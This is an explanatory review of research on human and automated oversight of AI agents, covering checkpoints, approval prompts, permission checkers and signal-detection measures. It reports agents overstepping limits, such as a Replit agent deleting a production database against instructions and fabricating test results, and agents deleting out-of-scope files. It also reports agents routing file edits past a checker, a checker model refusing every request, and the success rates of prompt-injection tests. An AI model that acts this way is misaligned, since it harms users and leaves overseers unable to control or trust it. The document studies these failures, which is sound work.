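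Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, tested checks of this kind. They watched eight people supervise agents and found that these supervisors usually confirm a result, look back for the first mistake, correct it and have the agent redo everything after it. The researchers used this pattern to build a model that places checkpoints to minimise the expected total time, weighing the time spent on confirmations against the extra work to redo when checks are too rare. In a test with 48 people, the checkpoints cut the time to finish by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them.

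That model assumes that a mistake can be fixed by spending time redoing the work. Nobody can undo the deletion of data that has no backup, so a company would need a check before any such action, even where the model predicts that skipping the check would save time.

Another option is to keep an action reversible until someone has reviewed it. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds back every change an agent makes to files until the user accepts it. The agent keeps working as if the changes had been made, and the user sees a list of what it has created, altered and deleted. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents detected and undid the damage themselves in eight. In the other three, the changes stayed on hold for the user to reject.

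On the server, the administrator would get one list at the end of the run, with "archive" marked as deleted and the invoices still intact. The administrator would see what the script did, instead of a prompt about the script, and would have time to ask the bookkeeper, but would still have to read the list. Holding back changes doesn't help with leaks, because nobody can take back a password once the agent has read it. YoloFS therefore asks the user before the agent opens sensitive files.

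## Can a system tell when it needs to ask?

An agent may fail to ask a person for help for two reasons. It may not recognise the danger, as when the server agent mistakes "archive" for leftovers. Or it may recognise the danger but still do better by its own measure if it carries on, for instance because its training rewarded finished tasks and asking delays them. Better detection helps only with the first problem, because the second depends on what the agent gains and loses by asking.

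### Training a model to act, ask or refuse

Many safety filters label each action either safe or unsafe. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) object in *SAFETY SENTRY* that this treats stealing a password, which nobody should approve, the same as deleting a folder, which the user may want. They trained a small language model, Safety Sentry, to choose whether to execute an action, ask the user about it or refuse it.

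For training data, the researchers set up nine real office applications with invented contents, including a ticketing system, a password store and health records. A language-model agent worked through tasks in them without making any safety judgements. Two other models then labelled each step using a list of fourteen patterns. These models had access to the task, the earlier actions and their results, and sometimes a note about the user's preferences. The researchers settled disagreements and checked the whole test set themselves. Adding records adapted from five public benchmarks brought the total to 9,203 labelled steps, of which 1,436 were for testing.

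Five of the patterns call for a question: a missing detail, unclear authority, a serious and irreversible action, a target that matches several things, and an unchecked assumption about the current state. The deletion at step 7 fits at least two of these. In the altered example, marking "archive" as scratch space looks more like a small routine update, which the patterns allow without a question.

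Safety Sentry gives each choice a probability and refuses if refusal is the likeliest. Otherwise, it executes the action only if

$$\frac{p_{\text{execute}}}{p_{\text{execute}} + p_{\text{ask}}} \ge \tau.$$

With probabilities of 0.60 for executing, 0.30 for asking and 0.10 for refusing, the left side is 0.67. The model goes ahead if $\tau$ is 0.65 and asks if $\tau$ is 0.68. A company can therefore make the model more cautious by raising $\tau$, without retraining it. The best-balanced threshold was 0.78 for the password store and 0.38 for the ticketing system.

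Chen and colleagues compared Safety Sentry with 18 other models. The table shows four of them, including the model that Safety Sentry started from.

| | Correct choices | Asked when it should have acted | Acted when it should have asked | Refused when it should have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, before training | 52.0% | 23.0% | 47.0% | 56.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.6% | 3.7% | 57.8% | 61.0% |
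| GPT-5.5 | 69.8% | 8.3% | 27.5% | 52.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.7% | 13.5% | 14.8% | 82.1% |
| Safety Sentry | 91.0% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 92.7% |

The comparison favours Safety Sentry because only it was trained on labels of this kind. Some of the other models' errors may be reasonable disagreements about when to bother the user. The 5% rate of missed questions also seems better than Safety Sentry's typical result. The rate ranged from 5.5% to 14.7% with agents built on different models and software, and was 16% in a separate training run of the same design.

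The researchers kept the email application out of training to test how well the model would handle an unfamiliar application. In this small test of 198 steps, the model made the correct choice 85% of the time, compared with 81% for Claude Opus 4.7. It failed to ask 7.7% of the necessary questions and asked needlessly about 16.5% of the harmless actions.

Needless questions matter more in practice than in these tests, where about a third of the actions called for a question. Suppose the server agent takes 1,000 steps, of which ten need a question and the rest are harmless. At the main test's error rates, Safety Sentry would ask nine or ten useful questions and 50 needless ones, so only about 16% of its questions would be useful. At the email application's rates, it would ask 163 needless questions.

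A system may also fail to ask because it relies on an old permission. Chen and colleagues took 100 cases in which the right choice depended on a note about the user, and replaced the notes with contradictory or outdated ones. The rate of missed questions rose from 5.7% to 12%. The server agent would make the same kind of mistake if it relied on last month's permission, which was for deleting a different "archive".

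### What an agent's confidence reveals

A separate model may be unnecessary if the agent can judge its own uncertainty well. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an agent built on Qwen2.5-32B, a 2024 model. The agent answered 300 questions that required facts from several articles, taking up to six steps for each. At every step, it stated the probability that its final answer would be correct. For comparison, the researchers fitted a predictor that used only the step number.

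One way to score such signals is to pick one step from a successful run and one from a failed run, and see how often the signal favours the successful run. Guessing scores 50%. The agent's stated probability scored 59% and the step number 56%, but the difference is too uncertain to show that the stated probability is better. The product of the agent's confidence in each step so far scored 63%, and its advantage over the step number held up after correction for multiple comparisons.

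When the researchers repeated the test with a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, its stated probabilities were clearly less accurate than predictions based on the step number alone. Across all their experiments, which covered four models and runs of up to 50 steps, the models' stated confidence was not consistently a better predictor than the step number.

The agent's confidence was also least reliable late in a run. At step 1, it gave itself about a 49% chance of success on average, and 66% of runs succeeded. At step 6, it gave itself about 45%, but only 13% of the runs that lasted that long succeeded. Only 15 runs reached step 6, so the figures for that step are rough. Needing six steps was a sign of trouble, but the agent's confidence barely fell. Averaging over all steps hides much of this problem because the early underconfidence and late overconfidence partly cancel out.

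Even an accurate estimate of risk would not be enough to decide when to ask. Lin and colleagues point out that two runs can be equally likely to fail when only one can still be saved, and a quick question would save it. In the altered server example, asking helps only before other programs overwrite the invoices, so an agent that waits until it is almost certain of trouble would ask too late.

Lin and colleagues also describe a "yes-man" pattern in tests where robots went ahead despite uncertainty about what they saw or could physically do. They note that a model may produce a useful warning signal but not use it when choosing its actions. In that case, a better signal wouldn't help, and the problem is how to get the agent to act on it.

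### What the agent gains by not asking

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models the decision to ask as a game between an agent and a person. At each step, an existing AI system proposes an action. The agent chooses to *play* (carry out the action) or *ask*, and at the same time the person chooses to *trust* or *oversee*. The person can change the action only if the agent asks and the person oversees.

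In the main version, both receive the same payoff:

$$R = -\lambda\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{unsafe}} - c_{\text{ask}}\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{ask}} - c_{\text{over}}\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{oversee}}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the penalty for an unsafe action, and the other two terms are the costs of asking and overseeing. Each $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Take a penalty of 50 and costs of 0.1 each, as in one of their experiments. Suppose also that 2% of proposed actions are unsafe and that an overseeing person catches all of them. The expected payoffs are then:

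| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | −1.0 | −1.1 |
| Agent asks | −1.1 | −0.2 |

Both sides do best when the agent asks and the person oversees. But it is also stable for the agent to act without asking and the person to trust it, because neither side gains by changing its choice alone. Asking only takes time if the person never checks, and the person has no reason to prepare to check if the agent never asks.

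Overman and Bayati's main theorem gives conditions under which more autonomy for the agent cannot harm the person. First, the game must be a *Markov potential game*. This means that a single function $\Phi$, shared by both players, tracks what either one gains by changing their own behaviour. The person's total value is then $\Phi$ plus a remainder $U$ that depends only on what the agent does. Second, $U$ must not fall when the agent stops asking, which they call the *ask-burden* assumption. If the agent switches from asking to playing in one state, the person's value changes by

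$$\big[\Phi_{\text{play}} - \Phi_{\text{ask}}\big] + \big[U_{\text{play}} - U_{\text{ask}}\big].$$

The first bracket equals the agent's own gain. If the agent gains 2 by not asking, and being spared the interruption is worth 1 to the administrator, the administrator gains 3. But if the questions also kept the administrator familiar with the server, losing them might do 5 more harm than the spared interruption does good. The second bracket is then −5, which breaks the ask-burden assumption, and the administrator loses 3 even though the agent gains 2. This seems a real possibility, because people quickly lose track of a system they only watch.

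The theorem also holds the person's behaviour fixed. In the table, when the person is trusting, the agent and the person each gain 0.1 if the agent plays. Both are still 0.8 worse off than if the agent had asked and the person had overseen.

Both conditions hold automatically when the agent and its user share one payoff, but in practice their payoffs will rarely match exactly. Overman and Bayati therefore prove a weaker result for payoffs that differ slightly. If each side's private interests change its payoff by at most 0.1 per step and the discount factor is 0.99, a switch that benefits the agent can still lower the person's payoff by up to 40, which is a weak guarantee when an unsafe action lowers it by 50.

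### Learning when to ask

In their first experiment, Overman and Bayati trained an agent to cross a grid, then put lava on its usual route. A simulated human overseer could only replace a dangerous move with a random safe one. With practice, the agent learned to ask for oversight near the lava and act on its own elsewhere, and the overseer learned to check its moves in the same places. Safety violations fell from about 15% to zero, with the agent asking and the overseer checking at about 28% of steps.

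The second experiment used 144 scenarios in which an agent has vague instructions, such as to give guests access to a smart lock without a clear guest list. One copy of a 30-billion-parameter language model played the agent, and another played the person overseeing it. In scenarios they had not trained on, the agent asked at 99.4% of risky points and 3.9% of safe ones. The copy playing the person chose to oversee at 99.8% of risky points and 2.7% of safe ones.

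These results show that the right payoffs can teach an agent to ask selectively. But the researchers had marked the risky points in advance and attached penalties to them, and no human took part. In Anthropic's trial, real people blocked only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If we put that figure into the example above, asking and overseeing gives

$$-0.2 - 50 \times 0.02 \times 0.864 \approx -1.06,$$

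which is slightly worse than the −1.0 for playing and trusting. An agent trained on this payoff would learn to stop asking, and it would have a point. The penalty for an unsafe action would have to exceed about 74 before asking became worthwhile again.

Overman and Bayati deliberately prevent the person in their game from overriding an agent that plays instead of asking, because they want to know what would make the agent ask by choice. Deployed agents often do have such a protection. For example, a coding agent's ask rules can force a question even when the agent would choose not to ask, at least for actions that somebody thought to list.

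### When only the agent knows about the danger

In the Oversight Game, both sides know how risky the situation is. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) drops that assumption. The agent knows something about the proposed action that the person can't see, and the person knows how much she values each result.

Tong's example is a warehouse robot that proposes a fast retrieval from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed. With a damaged bracket, there is a 70% chance that the stack topples, which costs 1,000, and a 20% chance that the item drops, which costs 700. The expected payoff is −840. With a sound bracket, it is +430. The operator can't see the bracket and thinks there is a 30% chance that it is damaged, so the retrieval looks worthwhile to her:

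$$0.7 \times 430 - 0.3 \times 840 = +49.$$

She would stop the robot only if she put the chance of damage above $430/1{,}270$, or about 34%. If she treats a question as routine, it doesn't change her estimate, and she lets the retrieval go ahead. Because the robot predicts this response and asking carries a penalty of 100, it doesn't ask. The stack probably falls, even though the robot predicted the accident and nobody wanted it.

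The result changes if both sides understand that the robot asks only when the bracket is damaged. The operator then learns of the danger from the question, and she stops the retrieval however safe she had thought it was. The robot doesn't know how much she cares about safety compared with speed, but asking is worthwhile if there is more than a 12% chance that she would want to stop. In the example that chance is 50%, and the agreement is worth 96 on average.

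Needless questions undermine this. In the 1,000-step example above, only 16% of Safety Sentry's questions were worth asking. If the robot's questions were no more reliable, the operator would still be below her 34% threshold and would let the retrieval go ahead. If she could inspect the bracket instead of only accepting or rejecting the plan, she might check it at lower odds. Even so, asking less often about harmless actions makes each question more informative and less tiring.

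Tong also shows how the operator could learn over repeated rounds. She might see a stack fall and become more suspicious. Or the robot might ask even though she will ignore it this time, so that she takes the danger seriously next time. In both cases the dangerous action goes ahead at least once before she learns, which is too late if it deletes a company's only copy of its invoices. The model also works only if the agent knows about the danger. The server agent doesn't know what is in "archive", so it has no private information to pass on to her.

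### Taking back control after an incident

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a production database despite repeated instructions restricting changes. It had earlier fabricated data and test results. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) treats earlier incidents like these as a reason for a person to take over for a while, even if the agent doesn't ask.

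They use a *Hawkes process*, a model in which each incident temporarily makes others more likely. In simplified form, the expected rate of incidents at time $t$ is

$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t_k < t} \phi(t - t_k),$$

where $\mu$ is the ordinary rate and $\phi$ is the extra risk from an incident at time $t_k$, which fades with time. Suppose the ordinary rate is 0.01 per minute and an incident adds 0.05, halving every five minutes. Just after an incident the rate is six times the normal level, and 20 minutes later it is only about 30% above it.

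Under the resulting policy, control becomes more likely to pass to the person after incidents. The person then works with AI help and checks it closely. If no more incidents follow, the person checks less and becomes more likely to hand control back. Each handover carries a penalty, which discourages constant switching. Because the policy sets how quickly a handover tends to happen rather than exactly when, it can't serve as an emergency stop.

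The evidence for clustering comes from two sets of records. The first covers 163 sessions of coding agents on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Yan and colleagues searched these sessions for incidents, meaning invalid actions or false claims about the project. They fitted their models on 85 sessions and tested them on the other 78, which contained 52 incidents. Including the history of earlier incidents improved the predictions by the equivalent of making each incident about 1.3 times as likely under the model. History also improved predictions in the second set, which has 950 benchmark runs with 270 failures, such as malformed commands.

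This is decent evidence that mistakes come in clusters, although the researchers describe it as exploratory. Their labels for the GitHub incidents are provisional, and an earlier test on 26 sessions was inconclusive. Clustering also doesn't prove that one mistake causes the next. A confusing project could produce several mistakes independently, in which case correcting the first would do little to prevent the others. Most of the incidents were minor, so they may not predict catastrophes.

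Yan and colleagues tested the policy itself only in a simulation, where it scored better than leaving either the AI or the person in control throughout. The best amount of human control depended heavily on its cost. In runs that started under AI control, the person was in charge 46% of the time. That share fell to 14% when human control cost 25% more and rose to 76% when it cost 25% less. Before using the policy, a company would have to estimate these costs and how much checking reduces further incidents.

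The model also assumes that somebody notices each incident promptly. In the failed command-line runs that Zhao and colleagues examined, the first visible sign of trouble typically came after recovery was no longer possible. The policy also can't respond until a first incident has occurred. If the server agent's only mistake is choosing "archive", nothing looks wrong until the deletion, and a person who takes over then can protect only the other folders.

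## Can an automated checker know what was authorised?

Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the planted dangerous commands in Anthropic's trial. In a later test, its checker allowed 13 of 24 actions that went beyond what the user had permitted, and the checkers in two rival products allowed an even larger share. The two tests measure different things. A command that wipes a disk looks dangerous in almost any setting, but a command that deletes an old experiment file may look the same whether the file belongs to the user, which makes deleting it fine, or to a colleague, which makes it wrong.

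### A benchmark of unclear requests

The tasks in the later test come from AmPermBench, which Ji, Li and colleagues introduced in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026). Its 128 operations tasks involve cancelling jobs on a shared cluster, restarting services, deleting stored files, or deleting branches (separate lines of work on a piece of code). The requests vary in how directly they ask for the action, how precisely they identify the target, and whether the target is in a low-risk or a production area. For example, one request names the job to cancel, "job-dev-4812-a", while a vaguer one mentions only stale jobs for a range of ticket numbers. For every task, a reference answer lists the targets that the agent may change and those it must leave alone.

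In April 2026, Ji and colleagues ran these tasks in Claude Code's auto mode with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them were *out of scope*, meaning they affected a target outside the permitted set.

| | Out-of-scope actions allowed | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Actions the checker reviewed | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
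| File edits that skipped the checker | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |
| All actions | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |

Over a third of the 253 actions never reached the checker. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting a stored file, it often edited the list of files directly. Auto mode didn't review these edits because the list was in the agent's working folder. The altered server example has the same gap.

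The checker also missed most of the out-of-scope actions it did review. It seems to have responded more to how risky an action looked than to whether the user had permitted it. In production areas, auto mode's miss rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, but its false-block rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. Overall, auto mode raised the share of tasks the agent completed safely from 29.7% to only 32.8%.

Anthropic had reported a much lower miss rate of 17% on real cases where an agent overreached. Ji and colleagues don't see a contradiction, since they deliberately placed permitted and prohibited targets side by side in their benchmark. The benchmark also discourages questions in three of its four kinds of task, where the request includes an instruction to act directly instead of asking a follow-up if the workspace provides enough information.

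### Three checkers on the same tasks

Yang and colleagues repeated the tasks in November 2026 with newer models and three products: Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. They recorded each action an agent sent to its checker, along with the checker's decision. They used the reference answers to label each action as permitted or out of scope.

| | Out-of-scope actions allowed | Permitted actions blocked |
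|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

The checkers barely distinguished out-of-scope actions from permitted ones. Codex's checker blocked 7% of the out-of-scope actions and 10% of the permitted ones, and Qwen Code's blocked 20% and 31%. Claude Code's checker blocked out-of-scope actions more often, at 46% compared with 37%, but with so few actions this difference could easily be due to chance.

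Each checker judged only its own agent's actions, so the table isn't a fair ranking of the products. The checkers' decisions also vary between attempts. Claude Code's checker judged the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

When the request named the target, the agents proposed an out-of-scope action in at most 3% of tasks. When it gave only a range of tickets and left out the word "my", they did so in 75% of tasks with Codex and 31% each with Claude Code and Qwen Code.

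### Stronger models and more information

Yang and colleagues found that more capable checkers missed more. When they sent the same recorded actions to a stronger model from each company, Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84, and Qwen Code's rose from 25 to 26 out of 35.

The stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused every request at the checker's second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Claude Code's misses therefore fell from ten to one out of 24, but wrongful blocks on a separate set of 224 permitted actions rose from 23 to 134.

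The researchers also gave nine models the same checking procedure, based on Qwen Code's. Even the model that best separated the two kinds of action missed 29% of the out-of-scope actions and blocked 30% of the permitted ones.

Giving the models more information about the targets didn't reduce misses overall either. It helped some models and hurt others. When the models were shown the results of earlier commands and each target's current owner and status, Claude Sonnet 5's miss rate fell from 80% to 56%, while GPT-5.6 Luna's (the model behind Codex's checker) rose from 36% to 53%.

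### Rules that nobody had stated

The most likely explanation is that the checkers lacked the rules that made the actions wrong. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke only rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in the results of earlier commands.

In the earlier case, the request didn't say whose experiment files to delete, and the agent proposed deleting another user's. To block this, a checker needs both ownership information and a rule that the agent may delete only the requesting user's own files. Without the rule, it can detect that the files belong to someone else but can't determine whether the deletion was authorised, because the user might be cleaning up for the whole team.

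Yang and colleagues varied the facts and the rules separately for all 143 actions. The table gives the average miss rate across the models they tested with the common procedure.

| | Earlier commands only | Results of those commands as well | Targets' current details as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original request | 58% | 62% | 59% |
| Request with the rules stated | 9% | 2% | 1% |

The facts helped the models little unless they also had the rules. The clearest case is cancelling a job by its number. A command to cancel job 4812 doesn't show whose job it is, so a checker can't apply a rule about ownership unless it can look up the owner. With the rules alone, the miss rate for these cancellations was 60%, and adding the results of earlier commands cut it to 4%. The checkers in Claude Code and Qwen Code don't read those results, so they can't enforce some of the rules that people write.

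Ji and colleagues' tasks don't fully support their description of the reference answers as a mechanical application of the limits in each request. One request asks the agent to delete "my stale artifact" for ticket 4812 in the low-risk area. The request doesn't mention the login or billing systems, but the reference answer permits deleting a file that belongs to the login system and protects a billing file with the same ticket number.

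The 81% and 93% miss rates are therefore a somewhat unfair measure of the checkers' judgement, since a careful person with the same information might also have allowed many of these actions. The rates are still a reason to be wary of vague requests, because the wrong files are lost either way. When a request leaves the permitted targets unclear, a checker could block the action or send it to the user instead of guessing, although it would then interrupt more legitimate work.

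### What changed when the rules were explicit

Each added rule briefly described what the agent could touch. The rule for one set of deletions permitted only files in the development area that belonged to a user called Alex and to the login system. It didn't name the files, so the checker still had to work out which ones qualified. The three products' own checkers then judged the same recorded actions again.

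| | Misses, original request | Misses, rules stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, rules stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

(The starting rates differ slightly from the earlier ones because the checkers decided afresh. Codex has a range because the researchers ran that comparison twice.)

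Misses and false blocks both fell, whereas making a checker stricter usually increases false blocks. This is good evidence that missing rules caused most of the original misses.

Codex's remaining errors had another cause. Its checker rates how well the user has authorised an action and how risky the action is. In the second run, it rated 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised. Of these, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but allowed 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk. Its stated reason was usually that the action was small or reversible. Better instructions from the user can't fix this, so OpenAI would have to decide whether a poorly authorised action may ever go ahead because it seems minor.

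Stating the rules helped the agents even more than it helped the checkers. With the original requests, 91 of 384 runs ended with out-of-scope changes. When the agents repeated all 384 runs with the rules in the request, none proposed an out-of-scope action. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex, and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code. Qwen Code left many tasks unfinished for other reasons.

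Even with zero in 384 runs, the true rate could still be about 0.8% if the runs were independent. The rules came from the reference answers, so they were complete and correct. Nobody has tested what happens when a busy user writes only half of the rules.

Separate research supports the general finding but suggests that the size of the effect depends on the tasks. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 76 pairs of requests that differed only in whether they stated what the agent was allowed to do. The agents ran in Claude Code without its checker. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took out-of-scope actions in 3.9% of runs when the request stated the limits and in 15.8% when it didn't. For another model, GLM-4.6, the share rose from 0% to 17.1% when the statement was removed. In a larger set of tasks that also varied in other ways, the effect for GLM-4.6 was only 2.6 percentage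 points.

One of their tasks closely resembles the server example. The user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files, one of which looks like a leftover but holds the only copy of some production passwords. Three of the four coding agents they tested deleted that file.

### Whether to ask the person

The user may well know the rule that the request leaves out. Someone who asks for "the stale jobs" to be cleaned up probably knows that the billing team's jobs are off limits, and would say so if asked. This is the strongest remaining reason to put a person in the loop, because a better model can't supply a rule that only the user knows.

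But no one has shown that users would catch these cases. Yang and colleagues didn't ask people to judge the 143 actions, and users who know a rule may still fail to apply it to a prompt. For example, a user may know that the billing team's jobs are off limits, but if the prompt shows only a command to cancel job 4812, they have the same problem as the checker because they can't tell whose job it is.

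The closest human evidence comes from the group in Yan's study who saw only the ten actions that a model had passed on to them. These included all seven that went beyond the task, and people approved 46% of those. If the model had blocked all ten actions instead of asking, it would have stopped those seven, but also three that the task required.

That result is evidence against asking people when the request already makes the limits clear. It doesn't settle whether to ask them in harder cases, because the prompts described each action in plain language and no action depended on an unstated rule about ownership. People might do better with their own files and colleagues, or worse if the prompt shows only a job number. Researchers could test this by giving people a shared workspace they know well, letting them write their requests naturally, and counting how many out-of-scope actions they refuse.

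Agents can't be relied on to ask at the right time, either. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, ran agents with no checker or approval prompts on 69 kinds of operations task, each worded in 32 ways. In 56% to 68% of the runs where the agents acted, they changed the wrong target or did more than the task needed. As the description of the target became vaguer, the share of runs with action that were safe fell from 67.9% to 8.6%.

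The agents asked a question in 1.7% to 44.5% of runs, depending on the model and product. The same model asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode, another coding tool. Agents generally asked more as the target became vaguer, but warning them that the action could affect a shared production system made little difference to whether they acted. The models were mostly small, so stronger ones may ask more sensibly. For now, the researchers recommend keeping a person in the loop for shared production systems.

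Asking the person for the rule before the run is probably better than hoping they remember it at a prompt. This suits many practitioners, since 81.3% of those Salerno and colleagues surveyed were more willing to grant a permission when its scope was clearly bounded. But the wording of the rule matters. On the server, limiting deletion to the log folder would protect the invoices, but with "delete only files we no longer need", the agent and the checker would again have to guess which files the person meant.

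### Results against deliberate attacks

In the tests above, the agents were trying to help. A checker must also stop actions that serve an attacker. In those cases the rule is usually clear, because almost no user wants an agent to send their passwords to a stranger.

Anthropic and the AI safety company Apollo Research spent two weeks testing auto mode's checker with artificial attacks. After Anthropic strengthened the checker, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement wasn't limited to the examples Apollo had shared. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. The 12% and 7% figures don't estimate the miss rate in ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

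Anthropic also commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection. The company tried 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's models in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with its automated checker, 5.83% succeeded. OpenAI released a new version of its checker shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the Codex figure may be out of date.

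The zero is weak evidence about auto mode's checker, though. With the permission checks turned off, only 0.09% of attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded. At that rate, 720 attempts would produce less than one success on average, so the models themselves seem to have resisted nearly all of the attacks, leaving few, if any, for the checker to stop. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the success rate was 19.03% with full access and no checker, so Codex's protections appear to have stopped a much larger share of attacks.

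Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, address this problem by testing the checker directly. They take a task with a known solution, generate actions that the task doesn't need, and ask the checker about each one, whether or not an agent would ever propose it. Each unneeded action has a weight $w$ that reflects how much harm it could do. A private action that the user can reverse has a weight of 1, and an irreversible one that affects other people or money has a weight of 27. The score is

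$$\frac{\text{total weight of the unneeded actions it allows}}{\text{total weight of all the unneeded actions}}.$$

Suppose a checker judges ten harmless but unneeded file lookups and one unneeded bank transfer, and a lower score is better. If it allows the lookups and blocks the transfer, it scores $10/37$, or 27%. If it blocks the lookups and allows the transfer, it scores $27/37$, or 73%, even though it allowed only one action. A checker that blocks everything would score zero, so the researchers also measure how many of the necessary actions it allows.

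In tests of five systems, including auto mode, neither the share of attacks that succeeded nor the share of tasks the agent finished predicted this score. A system can therefore have a perfect record against attacks because its agent never proposed the harmful action, even though its checker would have allowed it.

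## How human oversight is evaluated

Neither a clean record nor a high catch rate is enough to show that oversight works. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. To find that out, an evaluator needs four quantities:

- the harm prevented, compared with what would have happened without the overseer;
- the permitted actions blocked;
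- the time and attention spent;
- what the person adds to the system alone, including any checker it already has.

At a seminar organised by Langer and colleagues, the evaluation working group proposed measures at several levels. The last column applies these measures to the file server.

| Level | Proposed measures | On the server |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Documentation, overall success, costs | Whether the log shows who approved each deletion |
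| Overseer | Knowledge, motivation, efficiency, mental workload | Whether the administrator knows which folders matter |
| AI system | Performance with and without oversight | Invoices lost with and without an approval prompt |
| Support tools | How well people understand them, how well they detect problems | Share of risky deletions that come with a useful warning |

Only the third row measures harm directly. A company can keep perfect records of who approved the deletion and still lose the invoices. The other rows mostly help explain why oversight failed. Gaube and colleagues suggest checking whether the overseer had the right information, noticed it, interpreted it correctly and could then act.

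### Separating skill from caution

An overseer can catch more dangerous actions by getting better at recognising them or by blocking more actions overall. *Signal detection theory* separates these two effects by assuming that each action gives the overseer an impression of danger. The strength of that impression follows a bell curve for harmless actions and a second bell curve, with a higher average, for dangerous ones. The overseer blocks every action whose impression exceeds some threshold.

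Two rates describe the result. The *hit rate* $H$ is the share of dangerous actions blocked, which is 1 minus the miss rate. The *false-alarm rate* $F$ is the share of harmless actions blocked, earlier called the false-block rate. The judge's skill, or *sensitivity*, is

$$d' = z(H) - z(F).$$

Here $z(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a share $p$ of the curve below it, so $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.84) \approx 1$. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines $d'$ as the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. A judge with a $d'$ of 0 cannot tell dangerous actions from harmless ones. The *criterion* $c$ describes the threshold, and a higher value means that the judge blocks less:

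$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H) + z(F)\big].$$

The testers in Anthropic's trial blocked 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands, and Claude Code's users refuse 3% of ordinary prompts. Putting these together gives

$$d' = z(0.136) - z(0.03) = -1.10 + 1.88 \approx 0.8.$$

This is only an illustration, because the two rates come from different people in different settings, and some of the refused prompts may have been dangerous. The other two rows below use the rates Yang and colleagues measured for Claude Code's checker before and after adding the missing rules to the requests.

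| Judge | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People answering prompts | 13.6% | 3% | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Checker, original requests | 46% | 37% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Checker, rules stated | 92% | 2% | 3.5 | 0.3 |

The checker given the original requests had a lower $d'$ than the testers. It caught over three times as large a share of the out-of-scope actions, so it would rank far ahead on catch rate alone, but it also blocked over a third of the permitted actions. With only 24 out-of-scope actions and 52 permitted ones, the 95% interval for its $d'$ runs from about −0.4 to 0.9, so it may have had no skill at all on those requests. It also faced harder cases than the testers did. Stating the rules greatly improved the checker's skill and hardly changed its caution.

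The same arithmetic can be applied to Anthropic's trial, which did not measure false alarms. With a $d'$ of 0.8, testers would have had to refuse about two-thirds of the harmless commands to match auto mode's 89% just by being more suspicious.

### How cautious an overseer should be

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies signal detection to people checking AI-assisted work, gives the threshold with the highest expected value. The judge should block an action if the impression it gives is at least $\beta^*$ times as likely to come from a dangerous action as from a harmless one, where

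$$\beta^* = \frac{P(\text{harmless})}{P(\text{dangerous})} \times \frac{V_{\text{allow}} + C_{\text{false alarm}}}{V_{\text{hit}} + C_{\text{miss}}}.$$

The $V$ terms are the values of correctly allowing and correctly blocking an action, and the $C$ terms are the costs of the two errors. Suppose 20 of the server agent's 1,000 actions are dangerous, a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, and the $V$ terms are zero. Then

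$$\beta^* = \frac{980}{20} \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} = 0.049.$$

With a $d'$ of 3.5, a judge who uses this threshold catches 99.5% of the dangerous actions and blocks 19% of the harmless ones. With a $d'$ of 0.8, the best policy is to refuse almost every action, so the company could get nearly the same result by forbidding the actions without review. A weak reviewer therefore seems worth consulting only when mistakes are tolerable.

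A change to the interface can also alter how much evidence people require before approving an action, without anyone noticing. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) objects that studies of human-AI decisions usually report accuracy and how often people agree with the AI, neither of which shows this change. Two designs can produce equal accuracy while one makes people approve more often. For a file server, where a wrong approval is far worse than a wrong refusal, the design that leads to more approvals is worse.

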